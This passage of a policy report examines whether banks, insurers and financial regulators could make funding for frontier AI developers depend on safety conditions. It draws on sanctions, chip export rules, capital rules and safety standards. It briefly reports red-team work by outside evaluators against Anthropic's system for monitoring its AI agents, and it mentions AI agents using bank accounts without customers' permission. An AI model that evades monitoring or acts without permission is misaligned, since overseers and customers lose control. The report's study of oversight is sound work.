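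The United States meanwhile loosened its rules. Reed Smith's *Temporary US sanctions relief for Russian seaborne oil products* (2026) explains that the Treasury paused the American cap for Russian oil already at sea on 12 March, after Iran closed the Strait of Hormuz and oil prices jumped. gCaptain's *U.S. Extends Russian Oil Waiver Through June as Oil Markets Tighten* (2026) reports that the Treasury later extended the relief to newer cargoes until 17 June. In October, OFAC's *General License No. 135* (2026) allowed trade in Russian diesel, including imports into the United States, until April 2027. A London insurer had to follow the British cap throughout.

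Russia's income from fossil fuel exports reached €754 million a day in October, the most since December 2022. The war in the Middle East had raised prices for every oil exporter, so the high income doesn't prove that the price cap had no effect. Wickenden estimates that a fully enforced cap of $30 a barrel would have cut Russia's revenue from seaborne oil by a quarter that month. Full enforcement is a large assumption, because much of the oil now travels on ships that Western insurers don't cover.

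European governments are still debating the complete ban on services that the cap replaced. The EU adopted a legal basis for a ban in April, according to *Russia's war of aggression against Ukraine*, a statement from its diplomatic service (EEAS). It wants to act with the G7, but an analyst quoted by Euronews (2026) thinks it could go ahead if Britain, which has large shipping insurers, took part.

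Governments have also started to target the replacement insurers. *EU Targets Shadow Fleet Shipowners, Managers and Insurers in New Russia Sanctions* (Schuler, 2026) reports that on 16 November the EU announced sanctions on companies that own, manage and insure shadow tankers. The European Commission then proposed to ban tankers insured in Russia. *EU Proposes Ban on Russia-Insured Oil Tankers* (FleetLeaks, 2026) notes that the Commission had not defined "insured in Russia", and that researchers could identify Russian insurance for 52 of the 166 shadow tankers they tracked in August. Such a ban would at least let port officials check a certificate, which is easier than checking a price.

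A developer whose lenders or insurers imposed safety terms might turn to foreign funds and insurers, much as Russia used a shadow fleet of tankers to get around sanctions. But the developer would find it harder than Russia did to get equipment. Russia could buy second-hand tankers from hundreds of owners, while only a few companies design the best AI chips, and the US government already restricts where they can sell them.

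### What banks must do about AI chips

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers those restrictions. Exporters used to do nearly all the compliance work. *Bureau of Industry and Security Issues New Guidance to Financial Institutions* (October 2024) set out what BIS expects from banks as well.

The legal basis is General Prohibition 10, which bars anyone in any country from financing or servicing goods under US export controls while knowing that someone has broken those controls or is about to. Awareness that a violation is highly probable counts as knowledge, and a bank can't escape liability by deliberately avoiding the facts. The standard is still less strict than OFAC's, because a bank that is honestly and reasonably ignorant has not broken the rule.

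| When | What BIS recommends |
| --- | --- |
| Before taking on a customer, and regularly afterwards | Check the customer against export control lists. If it is listed and trades in controlled goods, ask it to certify that it has proper controls. |
| After payments have gone through | Look for warning signs, such as a customer who won't say who will use the goods, or a last-minute change in the payment's route. If the bank can't explain the sign, it should stop dealing with those parties. |
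| Before a cross-border payment that probably involves an export | Check the names against a shorter list of high-risk parties. If one matches, hold the payment until it is clear that the export is lawful. |

The shorter list includes companies and institutes that Commerce has singled out over advanced computing, such as Chinese supercomputing centres and chip designers. A bank can treat these names much as it treats those on OFAC's list. For everyone else, BIS accepts that banks usually lack the information to judge a payment before it goes through, and that exporters know more than banks about whether a product needs a licence. Banks may generally rely on what their customers tell them, unless they have reason to think it false.

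When a bank reports something suspicious, BIS may send back information that establishes a violation. The bank then legally has knowledge of the violation, and BIS expects it to stop financing those exports and, if necessary, drop the customer. Officials with investigators and intelligence reports decide whether there was a violation, and the bank only has to act on their decision. A government could use the same procedure for AI safety by notifying a developer's lenders once it had found a serious violation.

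Law firms read the guidance as a substantial change. Davis Polk's *BIS guidance expands export control compliance expectations for financial institutions* describes a significant expansion of banks' obligations, although BIS had adopted no new regulation. Winston & Strawn's *BIS Releases Six-Page Guidance Statement to Financial Institutions* (2024) says that most banks know sanctions well but have only basic controls for exports. According to MassPoint's *BIS Guidance*, some banks then set up wide-ranging protocols and required exporters to hand over details of their business. Banks had done the same with sanctions before they began to close accounts.

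### From shipped chips to rented ones

In May 2025 BIS issued guidance warning that using certain advanced Chinese chips, including Huawei's Ascend line, could violate US export controls wherever the user was, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS to Rescind Rule on Export Controls for AI Chips*. General Prohibition 10 covers finance, so a bank that knowingly lent money to buy the chips would also risk violating the controls.

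In January 2026 the government set conditions for selling some advanced chips to China. The exporter must confirm that no banned user will get access, even remotely, and the Chinese buyer must vet its own customers, according to Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026). Guidance in May confirmed that companies headquartered in China need a licence for such chips wherever they operate. It let genuine data centre operators keep using chips they already had, but Holland & Knight (2026) point out that it didn't define who counted as genuine.

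A Chinese company could still rent American chips in, say, Malaysia without ever owning one. BIS (2026) announced a rule to close this route, which took effect on 19 November. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains how it works. Anyone who exports or transfers advanced chips needs a licence if they know that the chips will go into a data centre that provides significant computing power to companies based in China or in certain other countries. "Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure of a chip's speed and precision. Nvidia's H100, a widely used chip from 2022, scores about 15,800:

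$$\frac{12{,}000{,}000}{15{,}800} \approx 760 \text{ chips}$$

That is a small installation by current standards. Operators can't avoid the limit by splitting a customer's work between sites, because the rule counts linked data centres together. The rule also applies if an operator takes on a Chinese customer later. Data centres already serving such customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence.

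The licence requirement applies to whoever exports or transfers the chips, but a lender violates General Prohibition 10 if it finances the chips knowing that they need a licence and don't have one. So a bank considering a data centre loan in Malaysia now has good reason to ask where each tenant is headquartered, who owns it and how many chips it will use.

### What a bank can see

A lender can answer those questions far better than a bank that only passes on a payment:

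| | Bank passing on a payment | Lender to a data centre |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Names of the parties | Yes | Yes |
| Type and number of chips | Rarely; the message may contain only an invoice number | Yes, because the chips are collateral |
| The tenant's headquarters and owners | Only if it investigates | Usually, from the contract and its own checks |
| Anyone to whom the tenant rents the chips | No | Only if the contract requires the tenant to report it |
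| What someone trains on the chips | No | No, beyond a general description |
| Whether the developer tested the model properly | No | No |

CoreWeave's lenders saw both customer contracts, so they could have spotted a Chinese tenant but not an unsafe training run, because the rent payments from a tenant conducting one would look like any others.

A lender also has weeks to investigate, whereas software has to clear a payment quickly. But the lender's findings can go out of date once the loan closes.

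### A list or a judgment?

The four rules put increasingly difficult questions to a bank or insurer:

| Rule | The question | Who can answer it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OFAC's list | Is this party on the list, or do listed parties own half of it? | The bank, from the list and ownership records |
| Oil price cap | Did Russia receive more than the cap? | The trader; the insurer has to trust a signed promise |
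| Remote-access rule | Will a company based in China get more than the permitted computing power? | The data centre's operator, and a lender in part |
| Safety condition | Did the developer take enough care with its model? | The developer, or an expert with access to the model, and they may disagree |

Sanctions are good evidence that banks will carry out someone else's decision if they can look it up and face heavy penalties for missing it, but poor evidence that banks could judge how a developer behaves. The oil price cap only required insurers to check a number, and they struggled because they had to get it from people with a reason to lie. Checking whether a developer tested a model well enough would be harder, because the answer can't be reduced to a number.

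A government could try having a public body assess developers and publish a list of those that failed. Banks could add the names to their screening software within days, but the public body would have to do the difficult work of assessment and would need the expertise that banks lack.

The government would also have to forbid loans for equipment that a listed developer uses, as the November rule does for the customers of a data centre. OFAC's ownership test would miss the loans for Anthropic's chips, because the borrower is AI XPV Platform, which Anthropic rents from but doesn't own. Lenders could comply with such a ban for direct tenants, but for everyone further along the chain they would again have to rely on promises.

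A company is also either on a sanctions list or off it. A missed safety report might justify delaying Anthropic's funding, but listing the company would cut it off overnight from most of the world's banks and from every business that relies on its models. Officials who would not risk a 50% rise in the price of oil to punish Russia would probably hesitate to cause that disruption over a missed report.

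## What could financial regulators lawfully require?

A government that hesitated to put a developer on a sanctions list could turn to the prudential regulators that already supervise the developer's lenders. These regulators are responsible for keeping banks or insurers solvent and the financial system stable. The Bank of England does most of this work in Britain. In the United States, three federal agencies supervise banks: the Federal Reserve, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which oversees national banks, and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits. The states supervise insurers.

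Financial regulators can make a data centre loan more expensive, smaller or slower to arrange, whether or not the bank agrees. But legislatures gave them these powers so that they could prevent bank failures and financial crises, and an AI model can be dangerous without causing either.

### What a higher risk weight would cost

A bank funds its loans mostly with deposits and other borrowed money. The rest is capital, which comes mainly from shareholders and absorbs losses first. Regulators decide how much capital a loan needs by giving it a risk weight. Under international standards, an ordinary company loan usually has a weight of 100%. A project finance loan typically has a weight of 130% until the project starts operating, because unfinished projects are riskier.

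Suppose a bank lends $1 billion to a data centre and must hold capital equal to 10% of the weighted amount. If the regulator raises the weight from 100% to 150%, the bank needs this much more capital:

$$\$1\text{ billion} \times (150\% - 100\%) \times 10\% = \$50\text{ million}$$

The bank has to replace $50 million of borrowed money with shareholders' money. If shareholders expect a return of 12% and the bank could have borrowed at 5%, the change costs it 7% of $50 million, or $3.5 million a year. To recover that, it would have to charge the data centre another 0.35 percentage points of interest. Major British banks have a higher capital benchmark of 13%, according to Financial News' *Bank of England's FPC plans lower bank capital floors* (2026). At that benchmark, the increase would be about 0.46 points.

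If banks had supplied all $34.5 billion of Anthropic's first chip financing and passed on the 0.35 points, Anthropic would have paid about $121 million a year more, or less than 0.2% of its revenue at the third-quarter pace. But banks were the main buyers of only the $6 billion A1 tranche, where the extra cost would be $21 million a year. The regulator would need a 300% risk weight, and a market with no other lenders, to add the 1.4 points that would cost Anthropic 1% of its May revenue. Borrowers would probably turn to private credit funds long before the risk weight reached 300%.

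A higher risk weight on data centres might not require a bank to hold more capital if it already holds extra to meet its leverage ratio. This ratio compares a bank's capital with its total lending and other exposures, however risky these are. Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England, explained in the Treasury Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026) that the leverage and risk-weighted requirements run in parallel and do not add together.

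### Limits, stress tests and guidance

Regulators also limit how much a bank can lend to one borrower. The international standard is 25% of the bank's core capital, so a bank with $200 billion of core capital could lend one borrower up to $50 billion. Banks must treat borrowers as one if they depend on the same source of income to repay their loans. A supervisor could therefore count several SPVs that depend on rent from Anthropic as a single borrower, even though Anthropic owns none of them. This is one of the few banking tools that can take into account the company an SPV depends on, but it controls only the amount of lending.

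A stress test estimates how much capital a bank would have left after an imagined crisis. In July 2026 the Bank of England published a scenario in which investors lose faith in AI's profits. In it, US share prices fall by 45% over six quarters, companies' borrowing costs rise by 3.5 percentage points relative to government debt, and British output falls by 2.2%. The Bank judged that its earlier stress tests, which British banks had passed, already covered a shock of this size.

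A regulator could write another scenario, in which an AI accident leads governments to halt training for a year. Banks would have to find out which of their loans depend on a developer's income and how long that developer could keep paying. This is probably the mildest way to make lenders ask about model safety, since a bank could answer every question and still make the loan.

Supervisory guidance sets out what examiners expect of banks. In the United States it does not have the force of law, although few banks want to argue with an examiner. Agencies can also withdraw it easily. In October 2023 the three federal banking agencies issued guidance on how large banks should manage the financial risks of climate change, and they withdrew it two years later.

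Insurance regulators can influence lenders that bank regulators don't supervise. American states require insurers to hold more capital against bonds with lower credit ratings, and they commonly limit how much an insurer can invest in one borrower. Some life insurers hold the riskier parts of data centre debt, so these rules could affect an SPV's junior lenders more than a higher risk weight for banks would.

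### What authorities did about AI debt in 2026

Financial authorities published a lot about AI debt in 2026 but imposed few new requirements on lenders. In March, economists at the Bank for International Settlements, which does not supervise lenders, warned that hyperscalers' "shadow borrowing" could also hurt banks. Insurance Journal reports that banks provide funding lines to the special purpose vehicles and joint ventures, so problems could spread to banks if a venture could not refinance its debt or had to call on a guarantee.

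The Bank of England also worried that long-term loans were funding equipment that might soon be outdated. Most of the debt so far had paid for buildings, but a building can also lose value if it can't support the latest chips. In July the Bank set out a framework for monitoring AI's effects on the financial system. Its supervisors were already testing complex deals in which banks pass loan risk to other investors.

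The Federal Reserve took its first close look at data centre borrowing in November (Lichtenberg, 2026, *The Fed's first close look at the AI buildout finds $3 trillion*). The largest US banks had close to $1 trillion of exposure to big technology companies, data centre developers, special purpose vehicles, private credit vehicles and electricity utilities. Federal Reserve governor Michael Barr warned that a sell-off could be worse because investors don't know who holds the risk. The ECB's *Financial Stability Review* (2026) adds that real demand is hard to gauge when suppliers finance their own customers.

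None of these authorities appears to have introduced a capital charge or lending limit specifically for AI debt. Bank capital requirements were instead getting looser. In July the Bank of England proposed easing its leverage requirement by 0.2 percentage points, though it planned more work before finalising the change. Bailey told MPs that the change mainly corrected an anomaly affecting large domestic banks. Barr objected to a similar trend in the United States, warning in June that lower capital requirements and lighter supervision could produce a credit "sugar high" (Campbell 2026, *Fed's Barr*).

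The Bank of England also has a secondary duty to support the government's policy on growth. In July it said new British data centres could help the economy and that it was looking for ways to remove obstacles to long-term investment. It would be awkward for the Bank to make such investment conditional on model safety without a clear instruction from Parliament.

### Are regulators worried about losses or about the models?

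Financial regulators are mostly concerned with losses. The Bank of England's market crash scenario begins with disappointing profits and doesn't require anyone to build a dangerous model. If AI companies took serious risks with their models but met their profit forecasts, that would be a good outcome under this part of the Bank's analysis.

The Bank discusses dangerous models mainly because they could help criminals attack banks. Its July report describes tests by Britain's AI Security Institute in which the latest models carried out multi-stage attacks on vulnerable networks. In the Bank's worst case, attackers quickly obtain such abilities from leaked or openly published models, banks can't fix their software fast enough, and the attacks disrupt payments and trading.

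By November the Bank of England was also writing about "challenges in aligning and controlling" AI agents, individually and in groups. AI safety researchers use similar language, but the Bank raised the problem because it makes cyberattacks and breakdowns a greater threat to financial stability.

In its July report, the Bank advises financial companies to repair software faster, check their suppliers and prepare to recover from attacks. It accepts that AI developers also affect how quickly people find and fix software flaws, but it doesn't ask banks to make loans conditional on how developers test their models.

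Other authorities have concentrated on how financial companies use AI. In June the Financial Stability Board (FSB), an international body that coordinates financial regulators, consulted on good practice for adopting AI. Among other risks, Barr has warned of trading programs that all react the same way and AI agents that try to use bank accounts without the customer's permission (Reuters, *Fed's Barr warns on AI risks to financial system*, 2026).

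Bailey came closer to linking the two concerns on 9 November. According to EconoTimes' *BoE's Bailey says AI investment poses risks to financial stability* (2026), AI investment could threaten financial stability if public trust in AI weakens. A serious accident could weaken that trust. A regulator could use this reasoning to justify an interest in accidents, but it would have to show that the loss of trust would harm banks.

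### Keeping pension funds out

The research and advocacy group AI Now Institute's *Institute Strong Firewalls That Avert Financial Risks* proposes restricting who can hold data centre debt. It says US policymakers should keep pension funds and other important institutional investors away from speculative securities linked to data centres. It suggests requiring funds to sell these securities, giving fund managers stricter legal duties, or making funds disclose how much they hold.

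AI Now proposes the restriction to protect savers from losses in a downturn. The proposal doesn't distinguish between careful and careless developers, so a developer could not regain access to pension money by testing its models better. The restriction might still slow data centre construction by removing buyers that can lend for decades.

Forced sales could hurt the savers AI Now wants to protect. If many pension funds had to sell the same bonds at once, they would probably get poor prices. A ban on new purchases would avoid this. Disclosure would be the easiest to introduce, and it would help address Barr's complaint that nobody knows where the risk is.

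Congress regulates private employers' pension plans through a 1974 law that exempts state and local government plans. A federal restriction written only into that law would miss those public plans, many of which are large investors.

### Can a regulator treat model safety as a financial risk?

Regulators already have the power to protect the soundness of banks, so they can try to justify a safety condition by showing that model safety affects that soundness. Otherwise, a legislature has to give them a new power.

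American bank regulators can order a bank to stop an "unsafe or unsound" practice. In 1981 a federal appeals court limited how broadly they can interpret that phrase. Gulf Federal, a savings institution in Louisiana, had charged borrowers more interest than their contracts allowed. Its regulator argued that this could damage public confidence in the institution. The court found that risk too remote from Gulf Federal's finances, and warned that accepting the argument would let the regulator police anything the public might dislike.

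In 2024 the Supreme Court told judges to stop deferring to agencies' interpretations of unclear laws, including laws that define the agencies' own powers. In October 2025 the OCC and the FDIC proposed to define an unsafe practice mainly by whether it was likely to materially harm a bank's financial condition.

The best case for a safety condition under existing law is a forced shutdown. Suppose a bank has lent $1 billion against chips that Anthropic leases, and the bank's regulator fears that a government might order Anthropic to stop running its models. To justify requiring safety reports, the regulator would have to establish four things:

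1. A shutdown order is likely enough to matter.
2. The order would stop the rent. Repaying the $34.5 billion chip debt over five years takes about $7 billion a year before interest, and Anthropic has $131 billion in cash. An order against one model might therefore change nothing for these lenders. A long shutdown of the whole company might, because it owes rent on much more than these chips.
3. The bank would lose money if the rent stopped. Selling the chips might recover most of the loan, unless the government had stopped other developers too. Broadcom would also cover most of the senior lenders' losses.
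4. Safety reports would make the order less likely.

Some invented figures show how much depends on the third step. If there is a 2% chance of an order each year, a 50% chance that it stops the rent, and a 40% loss on the loan when it does, the expected loss is:

$$\$1\text{ billion} \times 2\% \times 50\% \times 40\% = \$4\text{ million a year}$$

A supervisor could reasonably ask the bank to hold more capital against a loss of that size. If a backstop cut the loss on the loan from 40% to 2%, the expected loss would fall to $200,000 a year, and the supervisor would have little reason to object.

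The first three steps justify preparing for a loss, which the bank could do with more capital, a backstop or a smaller loan. Only the fourth justifies a safety report, and it is the hardest to prove, since a government might stop a developer that had passed every test, perhaps in response to a rival's accident.

That last possibility also gives regulators their strongest argument. A single bank can protect itself by demanding a backstop from Broadcom, but if governments stopped several developers at once, Broadcom might have to honour many of these backstops in the same month. A regulator responsible for the whole financial system has good reason to worry about this. A 5% loss on the $1 trillion of exposure that the Federal Reserve counted would be $50 billion, though much of it is to companies that would probably survive a shutdown.

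The argument also depends on someone having the power to order a shutdown. The EU's AI Act lets the European Commission demand that a developer restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model, and fine a developer that refuses. Congress has passed no comparable law. If it passed one, the financial risk of a shutdown would increase, and American bank regulators would have a better reason to ask about model safety.

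### Why American regulators would be cautious

American regulators who try to cut off an unpopular industry's financing risk a political fight and possibly a lawsuit. In 2013 the Department of Justice began Operation Choke Point, an investigation to find banks and payment companies that were helping fraudulent merchants take money from customers' accounts. Stopping a few payment companies was easier than chasing thousands of merchants, which is the basic argument for using gatekeepers.

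In 2011 the FDIC published a list of merchant types it associated with higher risk. The list included payday lenders and firearms dealers alongside Ponzi schemes. Some lawful businesses of the listed types later lost their bank accounts and blamed pressure from regulators. The FDIC withdrew the list in 2014, and the Justice Department ended Operation Choke Point in 2017.

People still disagree about what happened. The Justice Department's ethics office found no professional misconduct by its lawyers, but critics saw a campaign against industries that officials disliked. Much of the alleged pressure was informal, so it was hard to tell whether a regulator had ordered a decision or a nervous bank had made it on its own.

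The Supreme Court considered informal pressure in *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024). After a 2018 school shooting in Florida, Maria Vullo, New York's top financial regulator, urged banks and insurers to reconsider their dealings with gun rights groups. According to the NRA, she also offered the insurance market Lloyd's leniency for unrelated violations if it stopped doing business with such groups.

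The Court ruled unanimously that, if this was true, Vullo had violated the NRA's right to free speech. A regulator may criticise a group and may enforce the law against it, but may not threaten a group's insurers to punish its views. An appeals court decided in 2025 that Vullo was personally immune, because the law had not been clear enough in 2018.

The *Vullo* ruling protects speech, so it would not prevent a general rule about how developers test their models. But it would be a serious problem for an official who privately told banks to avoid a developer that had publicly opposed AI regulation. The developer could argue that the official was using safety as an excuse to punish its speech, and a record of private calls would help its case.

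On 7 August 2025 President Trump signed an executive order on "fair banking". It directed regulators to remove reputation risk (the danger that a bank's dealings will harm its public image) from their guidance and manuals, and to look for banks that had turned away customers because of their politics, religion or lawful business activities. The order favours decisions based on an individual customer's measurable risks, so a bank that refused all AI developers would be in a weaker position than one that refused a particular loan because the borrower's tenant might not pay.

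Regulators have worked to make this change permanent. The OCC and the Federal Reserve had already told their examiners in 2025 to stop considering reputation risk. In October the OCC and the FDIC proposed a rule that would forbid their staff to penalise a bank over reputation risk, or to push a bank to drop a customer because of the customer's views or politically unpopular but lawful business. The rule defines reputation risk as harm to a bank's image for reasons unrelated to its financial condition, so it would still allow the shutdown argument.

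Under these limits, different approaches to AI safety would probably fare very differently:

| What a US bank regulator might do | Likely legal position without a new law |
| --- | --- |
| Ask banks what they would lose if a government shut down a developer | Probably lawful |
| Raise the risk weight on data centre loans after public consultation | Probably lawful if there is good evidence of possible losses |
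| Require every such loan to include an independent safety report | Doubtful, because the regulator would have to show that the reports protect banks |
| Criticise a bank because lending to a careless developer looks bad | Contrary to the policy on reputation risk |
| Privately press banks to drop a developer because of its public views | Very likely unconstitutional |

### How Britain and the EU differ

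The Bank of England has more freedom to act on risks that build up across the financial system, which its Financial Policy Committee exists to identify, monitor and reduce. The committee can raise capital requirements for lending to certain sectors, including commercial property. This power might cover a loan secured on a data centre building, though probably not one secured on racks of chips.

Britain has also kept its guidance on climate risk. The Bank updated it in December 2025, less than two months after the American agencies cancelled theirs. But the guidance is about how climate change could harm banks and insurers, and similar guidance on AI would have to be based on how AI could harm them. A British court can overturn a regulator's decision if the regulator's real purpose was outside the law that granted the power.

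EU law already lets banks hold 25% less capital against some infrastructure loans if, among other conditions, the borrower has assessed whether the project contributes to environmental aims. In the earlier $1 billion example, a 25% reduction would save the bank $1.75 million a year. Legislators could offer a similar discount for loans that come with a safety report, but the existing discount applies only to essential public services, and few AI data centres would qualify.

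Banks would accept a discount on capital requirements more easily than a penalty, but it would let them hold less capital against a loan for a reason that might not make repayment more likely. Prudential regulators tend to dislike this, since a borrower with a safe AI model can still go bankrupt.

Britain and the EU can also oversee technology companies without going through lenders. The British Treasury can designate a company as a critical third party if its failure could threaten financial stability. Regulators can then make rules for the services it provides to financial companies and investigate how it runs them. In July the Bank of England was still stressing the importance of putting this regime into operation.

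The EU is further along. In November 2025 its financial authorities named 19 critical technology providers, including the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. American regulators can also examine companies that perform certain services for banks.

If British banks came to rely on Claude to find flaws in their software, the Treasury could consider designating Anthropic a critical third party. The Bank of England has warned that depending on a few AI developers for cyber defence would create a new risk. Designation would let regulators question Anthropic directly, rather than through an SPV or landlord. They could ask whether Claude would keep working during a crisis and whether a malicious user could turn it against a bank, but they would find it much harder to justify testing whether Claude would help someone make biological weapons.

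### What a new law could do

A legislature could avoid these difficulties by making the safety condition a legal requirement. American law already does this for flood insurance. Since 1973 Congress has generally forbidden regulated lenders to lend against a building in a mapped flood zone unless the borrower insures it against flooding. A federal agency draws the maps, the bank looks up the building, and bank regulators can fine a lender for repeated violations without having to prove that floods threaten its solvency.

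An AI law could bar regulated lenders from financing chips or data centres that a frontier developer would own or rent, unless the developer had a current safety certificate. The law would also need to cover private credit funds, which bank regulators don't supervise. The flood insurance rule reaches many unsupervised mortgage lenders through Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the government-backed companies that buy their loans. An AI law could similarly stop banks from lending to funds that financed developers without a certificate.

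Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January 2027. The law firm WilmerHale, in *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), expects AI to top the new agenda, with hearings and subpoenas. Committees could use these to find out who holds AI debt, without needing a new law. Senator Elizabeth Warren and other Democrats had already written to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent about this debt, and Warren would normally become chair of the Senate Banking Committee. A bill imposing a new lending condition would still need President Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto, and it would conflict with his policy on fair banking.

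Britain is likely to look for an international agreement first. On 30 November Prime Minister Andy Burnham proposed a "Manchester Compact" on AI, to be negotiated during Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), from the Prime Minister's Office, says the compact would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, and independent checks. It would not bind any bank unless governments wrote it into national law or regulation.

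Financial regulators lack a common definition of what developers should disclose, and the compact could still give them one. Britain is unusually well placed to ask the Financial Stability Board (FSB) to study how an AI shutdown would affect lenders in several countries at once, because the G20 created the FSB and Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England, chairs it. The FSB could recommend that regulators include such a shutdown in their stress tests, but each country would decide whether to follow its advice.

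## Who would decide whether a safety condition had been met?

A law or contract that requires banks to lend only to careful developers also has to specify how to identify them. Bankers and underwriters can't test a frontier model themselves, so they would need a written standard and someone else to judge whether the developer had met it. The sample loan condition used the developer's own safety policy as the standard and an independent assessor as the judge, but a contract could use a different standard or judge.

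### Which standard could a contract cite?

| Standard | What someone could check | Who checks | Legal status in December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A developer's own safety policy | Whether the developer did what it promised | The developer, sometimes with outside reviewers | Voluntary, unless a law or contract makes it binding |
| California's SB 53 | Whether the developer published a safety framework, followed it and reported serious incidents | State officials | In force since January 2026 |
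| New York's RAISE Act | Much the same, with a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents | A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services | Signed in December 2025, and due to apply from 1 January 2027 |
| The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI | Risk assessments, model evaluations, security and incident reports | The European Commission's AI Office, and external evaluators | A voluntary way to comply with the AI Act, which is binding |
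| AIUC-1, from the insurance company AIUC | Safeguards and test results for an AI agent | An accredited auditor | A private standard with no legal force |

A developer's own policy usually contains the most specific promises, but the developer can rewrite them. Anthropic describes its Responsible Scaling Policy as designed to evolve. The first version, published in September 2023, committed the company to pause training if its safeguards fell behind its models' abilities. The February 2026 revision made this commitment conditional on other developers doing the same. A five-year lease that cited only "the developer's safety policy" would have lost its most important term partway through. The lease could name a dated version instead, but a policy written for 2026 models may cover few of the dangers of 2029 models.

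SB 53 makes these promises harder to break because California can fine a large developer that doesn't follow its own published framework. The law also defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, a definition that contracts could reuse. But the developer still writes the framework, and can change it as long as it publishes the new text and its reasons within 30 days. Anthropic has both a Frontier Compliance Framework and a Responsible Scaling Policy, so a contract would have to specify which one applies.

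New York's legislature first passed a stricter version of the RAISE Act, which would have banned developers from releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The governor negotiated amendments that removed this ban and brought the law close to California's. The law is of special interest to lenders because the department that will receive developers' incident reports also supervises New York's banks and insurers.

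Neither state requires an outside audit, but Illinois's SB 315 requires large developers to hire a third party every year to audit their compliance (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, 2026). A lender could ask for a copy of that audit instead of creating its own process.

The EU's code is more demanding than any of these state laws. Developers that sign it must have qualified independent evaluators test their riskiest models, unless a model is similar to one already shown to be safe or no evaluator can be found. The Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover, which would be about $2 billion for Anthropic at its third-quarter pace and is much larger than California's penalties. But the code commits developers to a "state-of-the-art" safety framework (quoted in METR, 2025), and a banker has no way to tell whether a framework is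 state of the art. Developers send their full reports to the AI Office, so lenders would have to obtain copies by contract.

AIUC-1 would be the easiest for a bank to use, because it provides a certificate that lasts a year, with new tests every quarter. It is also the least relevant to training. A developer could hold a certificate for its customer service agent while running an unreleased model internally with no safeguards.

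None of the five sets a measurable level of safety that every frontier model must reach. A lender that cited SB 53 would learn whether a developer had kept the promises it chose to make.

### Government institutes

A government body is the obvious candidate to decide, since it doesn't need the developer's business. In May 2026 Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation assess their models before release, as OpenAI and Anthropic already did, according to Claims Journal's *Google, Microsoft to Give US Agency Early Access to AI Models* (2026). Britain's AI Security Institute has tested an early version of an Anthropic model (Future of Life Institute, 2025).

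These institutes advise developers but don't issue certificates. A contract can't oblige a government to issue one, and because the arrangements are voluntary, a developer that expected a bad result could stop sharing its models. Their work also depends on politics. OpenAI and Anthropic renegotiated their agreements with the American centre to fit the priorities of President Trump's AI Action Plan. If lenders began to treat the centre's opinion as a condition of funding, the centre would in effect be licensing data centres, a job Congress has not given it.

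### Evaluators inside the company

On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised outside evaluators continuing access to the company's systems, much like the access an employee has. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), he compares the evaluators to the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. Sam Altman of OpenAI replied that this was "a great idea" and that "we will do the same" (quoted in Reece, 2026, *Pacing the frontier*).

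Charnock and colleagues call these arrangements embedded assessments. Most earlier evaluators tested models from outside, shortly before release, so they couldn't see how the developer used them internally. In the first embedded assessment, in March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its AI agents and found several previously unknown weaknesses. METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, later spent six days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face break-in. They couldn't query the model involved and had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable.

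Anthropic began to carry out its promise in October. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), six METR employees now have company equipment and workspace, though Anthropic can require them to redact certain sensitive findings. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company is also working with the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture. Anthropic says evaluators should not own shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially.

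OpenAI's programme is narrower than Altman's promise. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors: METR, Apollo Research (no relation to the investment firm), Transluce and Goodfire. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that its access is not "employee-level". Transluce has six weeks, OpenAI decides whether it may see anything more, and it can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Apollo Research has six people at OpenAI for four months, according to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) explains that they can't publish what OpenAI employees tell them unless OpenAI formally confirms it or they can establish it some other way.

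In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), critics said that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal messages and that few can speak freely to staff. OpenAI replied that the industry has no standards for this work yet and that the company expects to deepen its relationships with assessors. It also said assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on an approved list.

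Even these limited arrangements give an evaluator far more information than any lender has, but getting a usable answer to the lender is difficult. Transluce will give its complete findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, while the public will get a version without the internal models. A lender without special rights would get the public version. A contract could instead require a short signed statement of whether the developer had met a named requirement, without the evidence. Financial auditors similarly publish an opinion on a company's accounts and keep their working papers private.

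Nobody has hired METR or Transluce to give a yes-or-no answer. They investigate and report their findings with ranges and caveats, as METR did when it estimated Anthropic's speed-up. But by the time an instalment is due, a lender has to decide whether the condition has been met.

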